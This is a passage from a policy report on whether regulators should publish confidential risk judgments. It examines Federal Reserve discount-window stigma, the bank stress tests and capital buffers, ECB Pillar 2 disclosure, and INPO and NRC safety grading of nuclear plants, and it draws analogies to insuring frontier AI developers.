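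La'O offered a rival explanation in 2014, based on predatory trading, in which competitors trade against a firm they believe is short of cash. In this theory, a bank pays extra at the auction because of the signal its loan sends to those competitors. Hu and Zhang object that the theory has winners always paying more than the window's rate, whereas they did so in only 21 of the 60 auctions. That count is a little unfair, because most of the later auctions drew too few bids to be competitive. But the seven contested auctions before late March 2008 also cleared no higher than the window's rate, which counts somewhat against La'O's theory.

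### Stigma from 2014 to 2024

The auctions ended in March 2010. *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar, 2024) examines whether stigma outlived the crisis, using confidential records that the Fed began collecting in April 2014. The records give the amount and interest rate of each federal funds loan, which is a loan of reserves between banks, usually overnight and without collateral. Banks with less than about $5 billion of assets do not have to report. The New York Fed published a revised version of the paper in March 2026.

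They counted a bank as showing stigma when it borrowed federal funds at a rate above the window's. The table covers American banks, except for the last column, which counts all banks with a window loan, including foreign ones. Small banks are those with less than $50 billion of assets. The second column leaves out the eight largest banks, which almost never paid more than the window's rate.

| Period | Small banks: share of federal funds bought above the window's rate | Other large banks: the same share | Small banks' average premium, in basis points | Banks with a window loan on an average day |
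|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 to 10 March 2020 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 17 | 1 |
| 16–17 September 2019 | 13% | 2% | 39 | 1 |
| 11–31 March 2020 | 43% | 36% | 4 | 89 |
| April 2020 to June 2022 | 1% | 0.2% | 6 | 30 |
| July 2022 to 8 March 2023 | 27% | 10% | 10 | 49 |
| 9 March to 31 May 2023 | 35% | 2% | 22 | 63 |
| June 2023 to 1 July 2024 | 49% | 5% | 13 | 52 |

The study's stated period is 2014 to 2024, but it has almost no evidence from before 2020 apart from two days in September 2019, when a shortage of cash disrupted short-term lending. This gap does not mean banks had stopped worrying about using the window. Before March 2020 the window charged a penalty, so market rates seldom reached its rate and banks seldom had to choose. The Fed dropped the penalty that month, and since then a bank that pays slightly more than its peers in the market can easily end up paying more than the window's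 rate. Part of the increase since 2022 may therefore come from a cheaper window rather than greater fear, although many banks still declined the cheaper loan.

Evidence of stigma reappeared in July 2022, eight months before Silicon Valley Bank failed. It was strongest on a day in December 2022, when domestic banks bought 39% of their federal funds above the window's rate. In earlier disruptions the signs had passed quickly, but this time they lasted more than a year after the failures of spring 2023. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar call this perplexing, because markets had apparently returned to normal.

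The data are fairly clear that banks did not avoid the window simply because they lacked collateral. During the turmoil of spring 2023, a bank that overpaid for federal funds could on average have borrowed 76% of the amount from the window against collateral it had already pledged. Much of that collateral was probably ordinary loans that private lenders rarely accept, so using it would have cost the bank little. Some reformers want to make banks pledge more collateral in advance. That would help a bank like Silicon Valley Bank, which had pledged too little, but it would not persuade banks that stayed away despite having enough.

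The extra interest that banks paid was small. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar estimate that small banks paid nearly $500 million extra in the year after the turmoil, which looks far too high. A premium of 13 basis points on the $1.3 billion a day that these banks borrowed comes to about $1.7 million a year. Charging a full year's premium on every overnight loan would give roughly $500 million. The greater danger of stigma is that a bank in trouble will wait too long to borrow from the window. Of 22 banks that suffered runs in March 2023, nine had paid above the window's rate in the previous 90 days, and only one had borrowed from the window.

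Outsiders who take a window loan as a sign of weakness may also be wrong. About 0.7% of all banks failed during the ten years, but only 0.4% of those that had used the window did. Among banks that had overpaid to avoid it, 2.4% failed, though that must be very few banks, because only the larger ones report their trades. If window borrowers are safer than average, their bad reputation has lasted longer than the reason for it. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar suggest that habit is one cause, because before 2003 bankers learned to do whatever they could to avoid the window.

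### Names after two years

Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Fed has had to name each discount window borrower about two years after the loan. The Bank of England chose a shorter delay of five quarters. The Fed also released the names of its 2007–2010 borrowers, in December 2010 for the auctions and during 2011 for the window. The news company Bloomberg had requested borrowers' names under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Fed failed to keep them secret.

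Two years should be long enough to prevent a run, because by then a bank's creditors will have been repaid or have newer information. But banks may fear for their reputation more than they fear a run. Stanley Fischer, then the Fed's vice chairman, suggested in 2016 that they did not want to be publicly known as recipients of a bailout.

It is hard to tell whether the two-year rule changed how much banks borrow. It applied to every bank from the same date, leaving no comparison group, and window lending in quiet times was already tiny. Indirect evidence suggests the effect was modest. In September 2019, banks of all kinds that overpaid for federal funds did so by an average of 43 basis points, almost the same as the 44 in the auctions of 2007–2008, when no law required the Fed to publish names. The two figures come from different markets, so the match may be a coincidence. The number of window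 borrowers on an average day also rose from one before the pandemic to about 50 in 2023–2024, with the rule in force throughout. The rule evidently does not stop banks from borrowing, though more might borrow without it.

Immediate clues to a borrower's identity may contribute more to stigma than the publication of names after two years. Before the pandemic, the discount window had about one borrower a day nationwide and an average of only $12 million in loans outstanding, so any sizeable loan would have stood out in the weekly figures. In 2020 the Fed stopped publishing totals for each district and now gives only a national one. This makes borrowers harder to identify, but the signs of stigma returned two years after the change.

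### Borrowing together

If stigma depends on who else borrows, strong banks might be able to remove it by borrowing too. In August 2007 Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wachovia each announced a window loan of $500 million. They made clear they did not need the money, and JPMorgan and Wachovia returned most of theirs the next day, according to Hu and Zhang. Thirty days later, total window borrowing had fallen to $207 million.

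The four banks' borrowing did little to help other banks. They borrowed publicly and said they didn't need the money, so they were easy to tell apart from a bank that borrowed quietly. An outsider who heard of a fifth loan would still assume that the fifth bank needed the money. Strong borrowers can protect weak ones only when the two are hard to tell apart, as they were at the auctions.

The eight largest American banks tried again in March 2020, announcing that they had borrowed from the window and meant to keep using it. This time they kept loans outstanding until December. Three days after the announcement, other domestic banks were still avoiding the window, and 83% of the federal funds that domestic banks bought that day cost more than a window loan. But the premiums were small, 165 banks had window loans at the peak, and the evidence of stigma faded over the following months. The Fed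 had also cut the window's rate by 1.5 percentage points and offered 90-day loans, so the large banks' example does not fully explain the change. The largest banks had no window loans from July 2022, when smaller banks again began paying extra to avoid the window.

Widespread borrowing may not reduce the stigma if it is secret. Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues found that a bank was no less likely to bid above the window's rate after many other banks, or many of its peers, had used the window in the previous week. That borrowing was secret. In 1932, by contrast, the later lists seem to have helped the banks on the first one by showing how many others had borrowed. Keeping every name secret protects borrowers from exposure, but it also hides the sound banks that would make borrowing look normal.

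In October 2008 American officials pressed all the largest banks to accept government capital at the same time. Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, told their chief executives that if they did not all take it, the programme would become stigmatised and the banks would remain at risk. Joining therefore no longer signalled weakness, but banks could still choose when to repay. In December 2009 the New York Times reported that Bank of America's plan to repay would help it shed the stigma. That left the banks that could not yet afford to repay looking weak. A compulsory AI backstop would have the same problem if developers could leave once they were strong enough.

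## Bank stress tests and capital requirements published by name

On 7 May 2009 the Federal Reserve named the 19 largest American bank holding companies, estimated what each would lose in a deeper recession, and stated how much capital each lacked. Timothy Geithner, by then Treasury secretary, backed the disclosure, which was nearly the opposite of his policy seven months earlier, when he pressed the largest banks to take government capital together. No run followed the disclosure. Regulators in the United States and the euro area now routinely publish capital requirements for individual banks, which is the strongest evidence against keeping every official judgment of a bank's risk secret.

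### The 2009 stress test

In *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, a speech given four days after the results came out, Fed chairman Bernanke (2009) said the review took about ten weeks and covered all 19 companies at once. Supervisors gave every company the same two scenarios for 2009 and 2010. In the harsher one, unemployment passed 10% and house prices fell by 22% in the first year. A company passed if its common equity (capital from ordinary shareholders) would still be at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2010, and if it met a similar test for a broader measure of capital. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets with riskier ones counted more heavily.

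Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and $60 billion of common equity. In the stress scenario it loses $70 billion on loans and earns $40 billion from its other business, so it ends with $30 billion. It needs $40 billion, so supervisors would publish a shortfall of $10 billion.

The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) estimated that the 19 companies tested could lose up to $599 billion over two years. Nine had enough capital, and the other ten needed about $75 billion more in total, ranging from $0.6 billion at PNC to $33.9 billion at Bank of America. Those ten had a month to produce a plan and six months to raise the money.

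Geithner (2009), in *Statement from Treasury Secretary Tim Geithner Regarding the Treasury Capital Assistance Program*, argued that the stress test results would let people judge the banks' strength for themselves. The Treasury also offered money through a programme that a Federal Reserve (2009) release described as a bridge to private capital for banks that needed one. Nine of the ten banks with capital shortfalls covered them without it. The tenth, the car lender GMAC, got more help from the Treasury through a separate programme for the car industry.

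### What investors learned

Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010) studied share prices around the 2009 test in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*. They concluded that investors had largely worked out beforehand which of the 19 banks would have capital gaps, but not how big the gaps would be. Suppose investors expect two banks to lack $5 billion each, and the test finds that one lacks $2 billion and the other $9 billion. The first bank's shares should do better than the second's, although both banks failed. The study found that, for a given expected gap, a larger actual gap brought a more negative abnormal return. With only 19 banks and a single test, the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than any estimate of its size.

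The market's reaction to later tests is harder to measure, because good news for one bank can cancel out bad news for another. If half the banks' shares rise by 2% and half fall by 2%, the average change is zero even though investors have learned a good deal. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017, cited in Ahnert et al., *Regulatory stress testing and bank performance*) avoided this problem by measuring the size of each price movement regardless of direction. They found larger price movements and heavier trading than usual when the Fed released results, especially at riskier and more indebted companies. They found no sign that the Fed's work led outside analysts to do less of their own.

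In a draft of their study, Ahnert and colleagues found that on the day of the results, passing banks' shares gained an abnormal 0.59% and failing banks' shares lost 2.06%. The price of insuring a bank's debt against default fell by 0.83% for banks that passed and rose by 1.72% for those that failed. These appear to be percentage changes in the price, so insurance that cost 100 basis points a year before a bank failed the test would have cost less than 102 afterwards. Creditors who expected a run would have paid far more than that. The fall in failing banks' shares is also less than half the average that Jordan and colleagues measured when enforcement orders became public. But few banks failed these tests, and Ahnert and colleagues warn against reading too much into the result for those that did.

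A bank that does badly on a stress test may have to cut its dividend, which would lower its share price even if everyone thought the bank was safe. Guerrieri and Modugno (2021), two Fed economists, compared the reactions of different asset prices to separate this dividend effect from fears about safety. They concluded that investors value the results both for what they imply about future payouts and as signals of resilience.

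All of this evidence comes from the prices of shares and credit insurance. Evidence on deposits would be more useful for judging the danger of runs, but there is much less of it.

### The stress capital buffer

In 2020 the Fed began using each large bank's stress test result to set a standing capital requirement, and that August it published the requirements by name. Every large bank needs common equity of at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. It also needs a stress capital buffer, which is roughly the fall in its capital ratio in the test plus a year of planned dividends. If the ratio would fall from 11% to 8% and the dividends equal 0.6% of risk-weighted assets, the buffer is 3.6%. The minimum buffer is 2.5%. The largest and most interconnected banks also face a surcharge. A bank that falls below its total requirement must limit dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

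The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists 33 banks with buffers from 2.5% to 11.5%. Fourteen are at the minimum, 18 are between 2.6% and 5.3%, and the highest is DB USA, an American subsidiary of Deutsche Bank with no traded shares of its own. The highest buffer among American-owned banks is 4.5%, so the range that ordinary investors care about is only about two percentage points.

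A difference of two percentage points can still be expensive. Citizens Financial has a buffer of 4.5% and Regions Financial has one of 2.5%. If each had $150 billion of risk-weighted assets, Citizens would need $3 billion more equity than Regions. If shareholders required a 10% return and borrowing cost 4% after tax, using equity instead of debt would cost Citizens an extra 6%, or $180 million a year. The true cost is probably lower, because shareholders should accept a smaller return from a bank with more capital and banks tend to hold more than the minimum anyway.

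On a deposit insurance base of, say, $200 billion, $180 million is 9 basis points, a third of the gap between the lowest and highest premiums the FDIC charges large banks. American regulators therefore publish one charge for risk but forbid banks to reveal another of broadly similar size.

### Pillar 2 requirements in the euro area

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks and gives each a grade from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk). It also sets each bank a Pillar 2 requirement, which is extra capital for risks that the general rules do not cover well enough. The ECB keeps the grades confidential but has published the requirements since January 2020.

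It did so a year before European law required disclosure, and the ECB's 2020 presentation reported that 108 of the 109 banks had agreed. This looks like the unravelling that theory predicts when banks can reveal their own ratings, since any bank that refused would stand out. But the banks also knew that disclosure would become mandatory in a year, so they gave up little by agreeing. Some investors needed the figure in any case, because a bank that falls below its total requirement may have to stop paying interest on certain bonds.

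Requirements on the first list ranged from 0.75% to 3.5%, with Ulster Bank's the highest, according to Agence Europe's *ECB sets out additional capital requirements for large banking groups*. Most banks' requirements are now much closer together. The ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025) puts the median for 2026 at about 2.25% of risk-weighted assets. The part that banks must meet with common equity is between 1.1% and 1.4% for the middle half of them. In November 2026 the ECB (2026) said that capital requirements would stay broadly stable in 2027.

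The same document shows how carefully the ECB keeps each bank's grade confidential. It reports an average grade of 2.5 for the 105 banks assessed, with about a quarter of them scoring 3 or worse. Some charts combine two types of lender so that readers cannot identify a bank in a small group.

European banks may advertise a good result, unlike American banks, which may not advertise their ratings or premiums. When the ECB cut Commerzbank's requirement for 2026 by a tenth of a percentage point to 2.15%, the bank said this reflected supervisors' confidence in its business model, according to RTTNews' *Commerzbank Shares ECB's Bank-Specific Capital Requirements For 2026*. The Lithuanian lender Artea bankas (2025) had a higher requirement, 2.55%, and disclosed more than it had to by also announcing its Pillar 2 guidance, a further non-binding amount that the ECB does not publish for individual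 banks. Neither announcement suggests that the bank feared how its depositors would react.

The ECB published its first list only weeks before the pandemic sent bank shares down everywhere, so it is hard to tell from later prices how markets reacted to the list.

### Why no run followed

Government support gave creditors much less reason to run on a weak bank in 2009. The Treasury was ready to supply capital, and since the previous autumn the FDIC had been guaranteeing new bank debt and the full balance of many business accounts. The published results showed that Bank of America needed another $33.9 billion in capital and how soon it had to raise it, and creditors knew the Treasury would provide the money if private investors refused.

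Nobody made a comparable promise of support when the Fed published its buffers in 2020 and after, and there were no runs then either. But those buffers differed by only a few percentage points and did not imply that any bank was short of capital. The gaps published in 2009 were large, but public money was ready to fill them. Defenders of secrecy have in mind a large published gap with no public money to fill it, and there is no American example of that.

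European regulators published bank stress tests in 2011, during a debt crisis in which several governments could not easily have paid for a rescue. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed in July and needed a bailout in October. This may show that supervisors are reluctant to identify a weak bank when they lack the money to repair it, in which case publication leads to overly favorable grades rather than bank runs.

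The banks in these programmes are also unusually well known and closely followed by analysts, and many creditors expect the government to save the biggest. Peristiani and colleagues found that investors had already guessed which banks had capital gaps. This would probably not hold for a small, unlisted lender, because outsiders might first learn of its gap from an official announcement.

Scheduled publication also helps. The agencies announced the day before what they would publish for each of the 19 banks and at what hour. Unlike an enforcement order, whose mere existence is bad news, an annual result for every large bank is routine, and depositors can see at once whether their own bank is unusual. But every case shares this feature, so nobody can tell how much of the calm it explains.

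The tests can also miss a bank that is about to fail. Silicon Valley Bank had grown large enough for the Fed's stress test, but its first was not due until 2024, a year after it failed.

### How a requirement differs from a rating or a premium

If a confidential CAMELS rating of 4 were published, depositors would learn that their bank might fail but get no added protection. A high capital requirement might also worry them, but it gives them some protection. If Citizens has to hold $3 billion more equity than a similar bank, shareholders will bear $3 billion more of any losses before uninsured depositors lose anything. A premium makes uninsured creditors, at least, less safe, because the money leaves the bank. An insurer that openly charged AI developers different premiums would not be adding the protection that a capital requirement does, unless it also made the riskier developers hold more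 money against losses.

Readers can also compare a bank's capital requirement with its actual ratio, which banks publish. A bank that needs 9% and has 11% has a larger margin than one that needs 7% and has 7.5%, even though its requirement is higher. A rating published alone would give readers no second number that could soften a poor result.

Publishing capital requirements by name puts banks' candour at less risk in the United States than in Europe. The American buffer comes mostly from compulsory data and the Fed's own models, so a bank gains little by holding back in conversations with examiners. The European requirement depends more on supervisors' judgment, which makes it the closer parallel to a published rating. Nobody seems to have measured whether European banks became less frank after 2020.

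### How much to disclose

Goldstein and Leitner's model, in which banks survive by pooling their risks, explains why a supervisor might publish coarse grades. Suppose seven banks have assets worth 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and a bank survives only if investors value it at 1 or more. If the supervisor publishes only pass or fail grades, and fails only the bank worth 0.5, investors value each of the other six at their average of 1, and all six survive.

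This works only if the strong banks accept it. Suppose the bank worth 1.3 knows its own value and refuses to let investors price it at 1. Without it, the other five passing banks average 0.94, so the supervisor must also fail the bank worth 0.7 to restore the average to 1. If the bank worth 1.2 leaves too, the supervisor must also fail the one worth 0.8. Goldstein and Leitner show that when banks know their own condition, the best system may need several grades and may even give a weaker bank a better grade than a stronger one. A regulator would probably struggle to defend that in public.

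The ECB publishes banks' requirements but withholds their grades, which is roughly a form of partial disclosure. The Fed discloses more. Although 14 banks share its 2.5% minimum, it also publishes how far each tested bank's capital would fall, so anyone can tell most of the 14 apart. Whether this does harm depends on how much investors already know. If they can tell the banks apart anyway, as they mostly could in 2009, secrecy would not hide the weaker banks among the stronger ones.

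### Banks that prepare for the test

The more a regulator reveals about its test, the easier it is for banks to arrange their assets to suit it. Suppose the Fed's model predicts losses of 10% on office loans and 6% on company loans, when both would actually lose 8%. A bank that moves $10 billion from office loans to company loans cuts its predicted losses by $400 million without becoming safer. If it has $150 billion of risk-weighted assets, its required buffer falls by about 0.27 percentage points. If every bank makes the same move, they will all be exposed to the same mistake in the model.

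The Fed has nevertheless decided to reveal more. Bank trade groups sued it in December 2024 for a larger say in the stress test. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to publish its models and scenarios every year and to invite comments before major changes took effect. It adopted the plan by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). From 2028 it will also base each bank's buffer on the average of two years' results. The Fed expects the changes to make requirements about half as volatile from year to year, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, 鲍's report for a Chinese financial news site. But if a bank's predicted losses jump, averaging means its first new requirement will reflect only half of the jump.

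A senior Fed official had conceded in February that publishing scenarios early could encourage banks to adjust their balance sheets, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. The official said examiners can watch for such changes and act on them, as quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. That may be right, but it makes the public test depend on the confidential examinations it was supposed to supplement. The 2025 proposal included a more mechanical safeguard, which was to use balance sheets from 30 September instead of 31 December, though the Fed proposed this mainly to make time for comments. If the scenarios come out after that date, a bank cannot rearrange its loans for that year's test, though it can still study the models and prepare for the next one.

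Michael Barr, a Fed governor, cast the dissenting vote. He had already objected when the Fed froze the buffers until 2027 so that the public could comment on its models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, said the comment process would make the tests stagnate and criticized the freeze for keeping buffers at "outdated levels". The Fed still ran a test in 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that the banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since 2020, but the results did not change any bank's requirement. The 4.5% buffer that the Fed publishes for Citizens still comes from the 2024 test, which used the bank's balance sheet from the end of 2023. That balance sheet is now almost three years old, about twice the age that a CAMELS rating normally reaches before examiners replace it.

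## Confidential and public safety grades for nuclear plants

If publishing a nuclear power plant's safety grade does harm, the likely causes are stigma and lost candour, since a plant has no depositors who could start a run. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American plants, publishes its grades, while an industry body inspects the same plants and keeps its grades private.

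Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. They feared that another accident anywhere could close every plant, because the country had other ways to make electricity. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes a chief executive of the time who told the others that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee".

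### How the institute grades a plant

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's methods in 2011, when it was looking for a model that oil companies could copy. Every two years a team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for just that inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, watched people work on site for two weeks, and took another week or two to write and review its report.

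The grades run from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites had a 1, between 40% and 50% had a 2, and the remaining 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. A 5 means the plant must shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

Once a year INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives (26 in 2011) in a private room and shows them every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. One executive called this method "management by embarrassment" and told the political scientist Joseph Rees, whom Taylor and Wolak quote, that "none of us want to be viewed as a poor performer among our peers".

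At a larger dinner afterwards, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. The other guests can infer that any unnamed plant has a worse grade, which is the kind of inference from silence that American bank regulators try to prevent. Suppose 26 plants have a 1, 32 have a 2 and eight have a 3 or 4. Before the dinner, a guest who knows only these totals would give any plant a 12% chance of being among the worst eight. Afterwards, the guest would give each of the 40 unnamed plants a 20% chance. The signal is weak because 32 of those 40 have a respectable 2. The guests also have no deposits to withdraw, as a bank's customers would.

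### Pressure from peers, and its limits

The standard example of INPO's power is Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including staff asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and sterner letters. In 1988 a panel of industry executives condemned Philadelphia Electric's recovery plan, and several of the company's top managers lost their jobs.

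Taylor and Wolak treat this as a victory for private pressure, but they leave out that the NRC ordered the plant shut in March 1987. By then INPO had been complaining for more than two years. The managers needed the NRC's permission to restart, which gave the industry panel's verdict much of its force. Peers can evidently help remove bad managers without publishing a grade, though here a public regulator had already stopped the plant from earning money.

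Peer pressure may also depend on how much companies compete. In the 1980s most utilities sold power at regulated prices in their own territories, so they didn't gain customers when another utility was embarrassed, and they had good reason to lend that utility experts. Michael Bromwich, then head of the federal offshore drilling regulator, warned the oil spill commission that oil companies might resist inspections that could reveal their technical secrets to one another. Frontier AI developers would have at least as much reason to object to such inspections.

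### What a good grade saves

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer, owned by the utilities it covers. It pays for damage and decontamination at their plants, and for some of the cost of replacement power during an outage. According to the oil spill commission, plants with top INPO grades paid lower premiums, and NEIL's staff could view the grades at INPO's office at least once a year but did not get copies. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, had described wider access two decades earlier in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), which found that NEIL received INPO's evaluation reports themselves.

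Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) does not appear to publish how much a grade affects a plant's premium. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* calls the grade "a consideration" in insurance costs, and the oil spill commission gives no figure either. But some premiums are public and suggest how large the saving could be. NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014), which is in the NRC's public files, set a premium of $4,785,000 for the year for the South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors.

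If a poor grade raised that premium by a hypothetical 20%, the plant would pay an extra $957,000. That is less than the value of one day's output from one of its reactors, which can produce about 1,300 megawatts, worth about $1.6 million a day at $50 per megawatt-hour. The plant also buys other cover from NEIL, so the full effect could be several times larger, but it would still be small beside the cost of a long shutdown. The commission called the financial incentive to follow INPO's advice "tremendous". That seems true mainly because a utility that left INPO would risk losing its insurance altogether, which no utility had done.

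The policy also gives utilities a financial reason to care about one another's grades. If NEIL's losses exceed its funds, it can charge each member up to ten times its annual premium, which for South Texas means up to $47.85 million. Unlike the banks that had to help pay for Silicon Valley Bank's failure, nuclear executives see one another's grades every year and can put pressure on the worst plants. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suggest that frontier AI developers may need a mutual of their own.

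Publishing the South Texas premium did not reveal the plant's grade. The plant had paid $1,323,600 under the 2001 policy with the same title, so its premium more than tripled in 13 years. The cause could be a worse grade, broader cover or higher prices for everyone. Outsiders can infer a small bank's grade from its premium only because they know the FDIC's formula. An insurer could therefore publish its premiums and still protect the grades by keeping part of its formula private, but its prices would then be harder to check.

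American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that covers harm to the public from nuclear accidents, does without INPO's grades. GAO reported that liability insurers did not receive INPO's reports. The pool inspects plants itself and adds a surcharge for those it considers riskier. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reports that the pool's risk factor correlates with the NRC's reports and with an INPO safety index that is usually private. Bank regulators forbid banks to disclose their CAMELS ratings to their liability insurers, which have no comparable inspectors of their own.

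### The fight over the institute's reports

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the NRC for a set of INPO's reports under the Freedom of Information Act. These reports were separate from the graded evaluations. They analysed equipment failures and mistakes at particular plants so that other plants could avoid them, and drew on candid comments by plant employees, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). INPO circulated them to utilities and gave them to the NRC voluntarily.

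The act exempts confidential business information. Under a 1974 test from the federal appeals court in Washington, an agency could withhold such information if disclosure would make similar information harder to obtain or harm the supplier's competitive position. Because the NRC could have compelled utilities to supply the facts, it could not easily claim that disclosure would cut off its supply. It argued instead that people would say less if the reports were disclosed, making the reports less useful.

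The U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) traces the history of that argument in court. A trial judge accepted it in 1986, but the following year the appeals court asked for evidence of exactly how the quality would suffer. The trial judge accepted it again in 1990, and a second appeals panel again found the evidence insufficient. The full appeals court then reheard the case and ruled for the NRC, seven to four, in August 1992. It decided that information a company supplies voluntarily is exempt if the company would not normally release it to the public.

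Under the new rule, INPO won without having to prove that publication would end candour. In an unrelated case in 2019, the Supreme Court widened the exemption further by deciding that a company need not show that disclosure would hurt it competitively. An AI developer that volunteered its private test results to a government insurer could probably rely on the same exemption.

INPO's own history provides better evidence about candour. INPO first sent its plant evaluations to the whole industry, hoping to shame poor performers. Rees read dozens of them and found that the inspectors had softened their criticism because chief executives worried about what such reports might do to their companies. INPO then restricted each report to the plant's owner, and its chief executive said in 2010 that this had made discussions more open. He had an obvious interest in defending confidentiality, but Rees's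 findings support him. At least some of the lost candour was the inspectors', and it was lost before the public had seen any of the reports.

INPO kept showing executives one another's grades after it stopped sharing the reports. This suggests that a grade can be shared more widely than the evidence for it, although executives meeting privately are a much smaller audience than the public. If a government insurer published only an AI developer's rate, what engineers told its inspectors would stay private, but they might still hold back anything likely to raise the rate.

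### The regulator's watch list

In the mid-1980s the NRC's senior managers began meeting about twice a year to decide which plants worried them most, and the agency published the names in what the press called the watch list. Some listed plants could keep running under close supervision, while others had shut down and needed the commissioners' approval to restart. The NRC also published scores for areas such as operations and maintenance. Utilities complained that the managers chose the listed plants in private and by unclear standards.

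Listings usually followed months of bad news, so their own effect on a utility's shares is hard to separate. The NRC put the Millstone plant in Connecticut on the list in January 1996 and moved it to the worst category that June, after all three of its reactors had shut. Shares in its owner, Northeast Utilities, fell heavily that year. But the company was also paying for repairs and buying power to replace the reactors' output, which would have hurt its shares even without the listing. Jordan and colleagues' study of bank enforcement orders is better evidence of an official label's effect, because it screened out cases like this.

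### Colours and columns

In 2000, the NRC replaced the watch list with a system that covers every plant. Each inspection finding gets a colour based on how much the problem mattered for safety. For most reactor faults, green means the problem added less than one in a million to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. White means up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red anything higher. Statistics that utilities report, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, also get colours. The NRC then combines the results to place each plant in a column, and publishes the placement. The columns are roughly as follows.

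| Column | Typical reason | NRC's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All results green | Routine inspections |
| 2 | One or two white results | Extra inspection of the problem |
| 3 | One yellow result or several white ones | Wider inspection of the causes |
| 4 | One red result, several yellow ones or a long-running weakness | Intensive inspection and binding commitments |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The plant may not run |

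Most plants are usually in column 1, so the public grade does little to distinguish them. INPO separates many of the same plants into 1s and 2s because it measures them against a standard of excellence, whereas the NRC looks for departures from its requirements. The NRC also withholds the details of security weaknesses because they could help an attacker. Bank ratings rarely raise that problem, but an AI developer's rating might if its premium was high because of a flaw that outsiders could exploit.

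Two plants owned by Entergy entered column 4 in 2015. One of them, Pilgrim in Massachusetts, sold its power at market prices. That October, Entergy announced that it would close Pilgrim, blaming low prices and rising costs. The other plant, Arkansas Nuclear One, served customers at regulated rates. Entergy kept it open, paid for the improvements and got it back into column 1 in 2018. The cost of satisfying the NRC may have helped to close Pilgrim, but a bad public grade evidently did not force the closure of a plant that could recover its costs.

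### Two systems that lean on each other

The public and confidential grades have coexisted for decades, but they are not fully independent. NRC inspectors read INPO's evaluations at the plant but are not allowed to take copies, which keeps them out of government files that the public can request. INPO tells the NRC about serious problems. GAO found that in 1982 the NRC cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work.

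The private system also replaced some public warnings. Around 1990 the NRC published about 90 warnings a year about problems that might affect several plants. Over two years, it decided not to publish about 12 others because INPO had already told the industry. One of these concerned badly set relief valves at three plants. The utilities knew about the problem, and most of the individual incidents were on the public record, but the public did not learn that the NRC thought other plants might be at risk. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its warnings whether or not INPO had sent its own.

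### Who deserves credit for safer plants

American reactors have become much more reliable. They produced less than half of their possible output in the early 1970s and about 91% in 2010. Taylor and Wolak cite a 1996 study that found unplanned outages became less likely after Three Mile Island, and that the plants that had performed worst before the accident improved most. Pressure on the weakest plants could explain that pattern, but those plants also had the most room to improve.

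INPO's index of safety and performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004. The index counts output as well as safety, and other things changed in those years. Larger companies took over plants from small owners, plants that ran without interruption earned more in wholesale markets, and the NRC introduced its colour-coded grades. Taylor and Wolak credit INPO with a major part in the long improvement, but every American plant belongs to INPO and has an NRC grade, so there is no comparison group without them.

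Both systems also missed one of the worst problems of the period. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Until then, the NRC had regarded the plant as a good performer, and INPO's inspections had not led to the hole's discovery.

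## How AI developers are already judged, in public and in private

No regulator grades frontier AI developers the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission grades reactors, but governments and private groups already judge these developers. American officials have published test results for Chinese models and excluded one American developer from defence work. Campaigners give developers letter grades, and outside testers inspect companies' internal systems on negotiated terms. Some of these judgments were mixed with a trade rivalry or a political quarrel, so a developer's later losses do not necessarily measure the stigma of a bad safety grade.

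### Published tests of Chinese models

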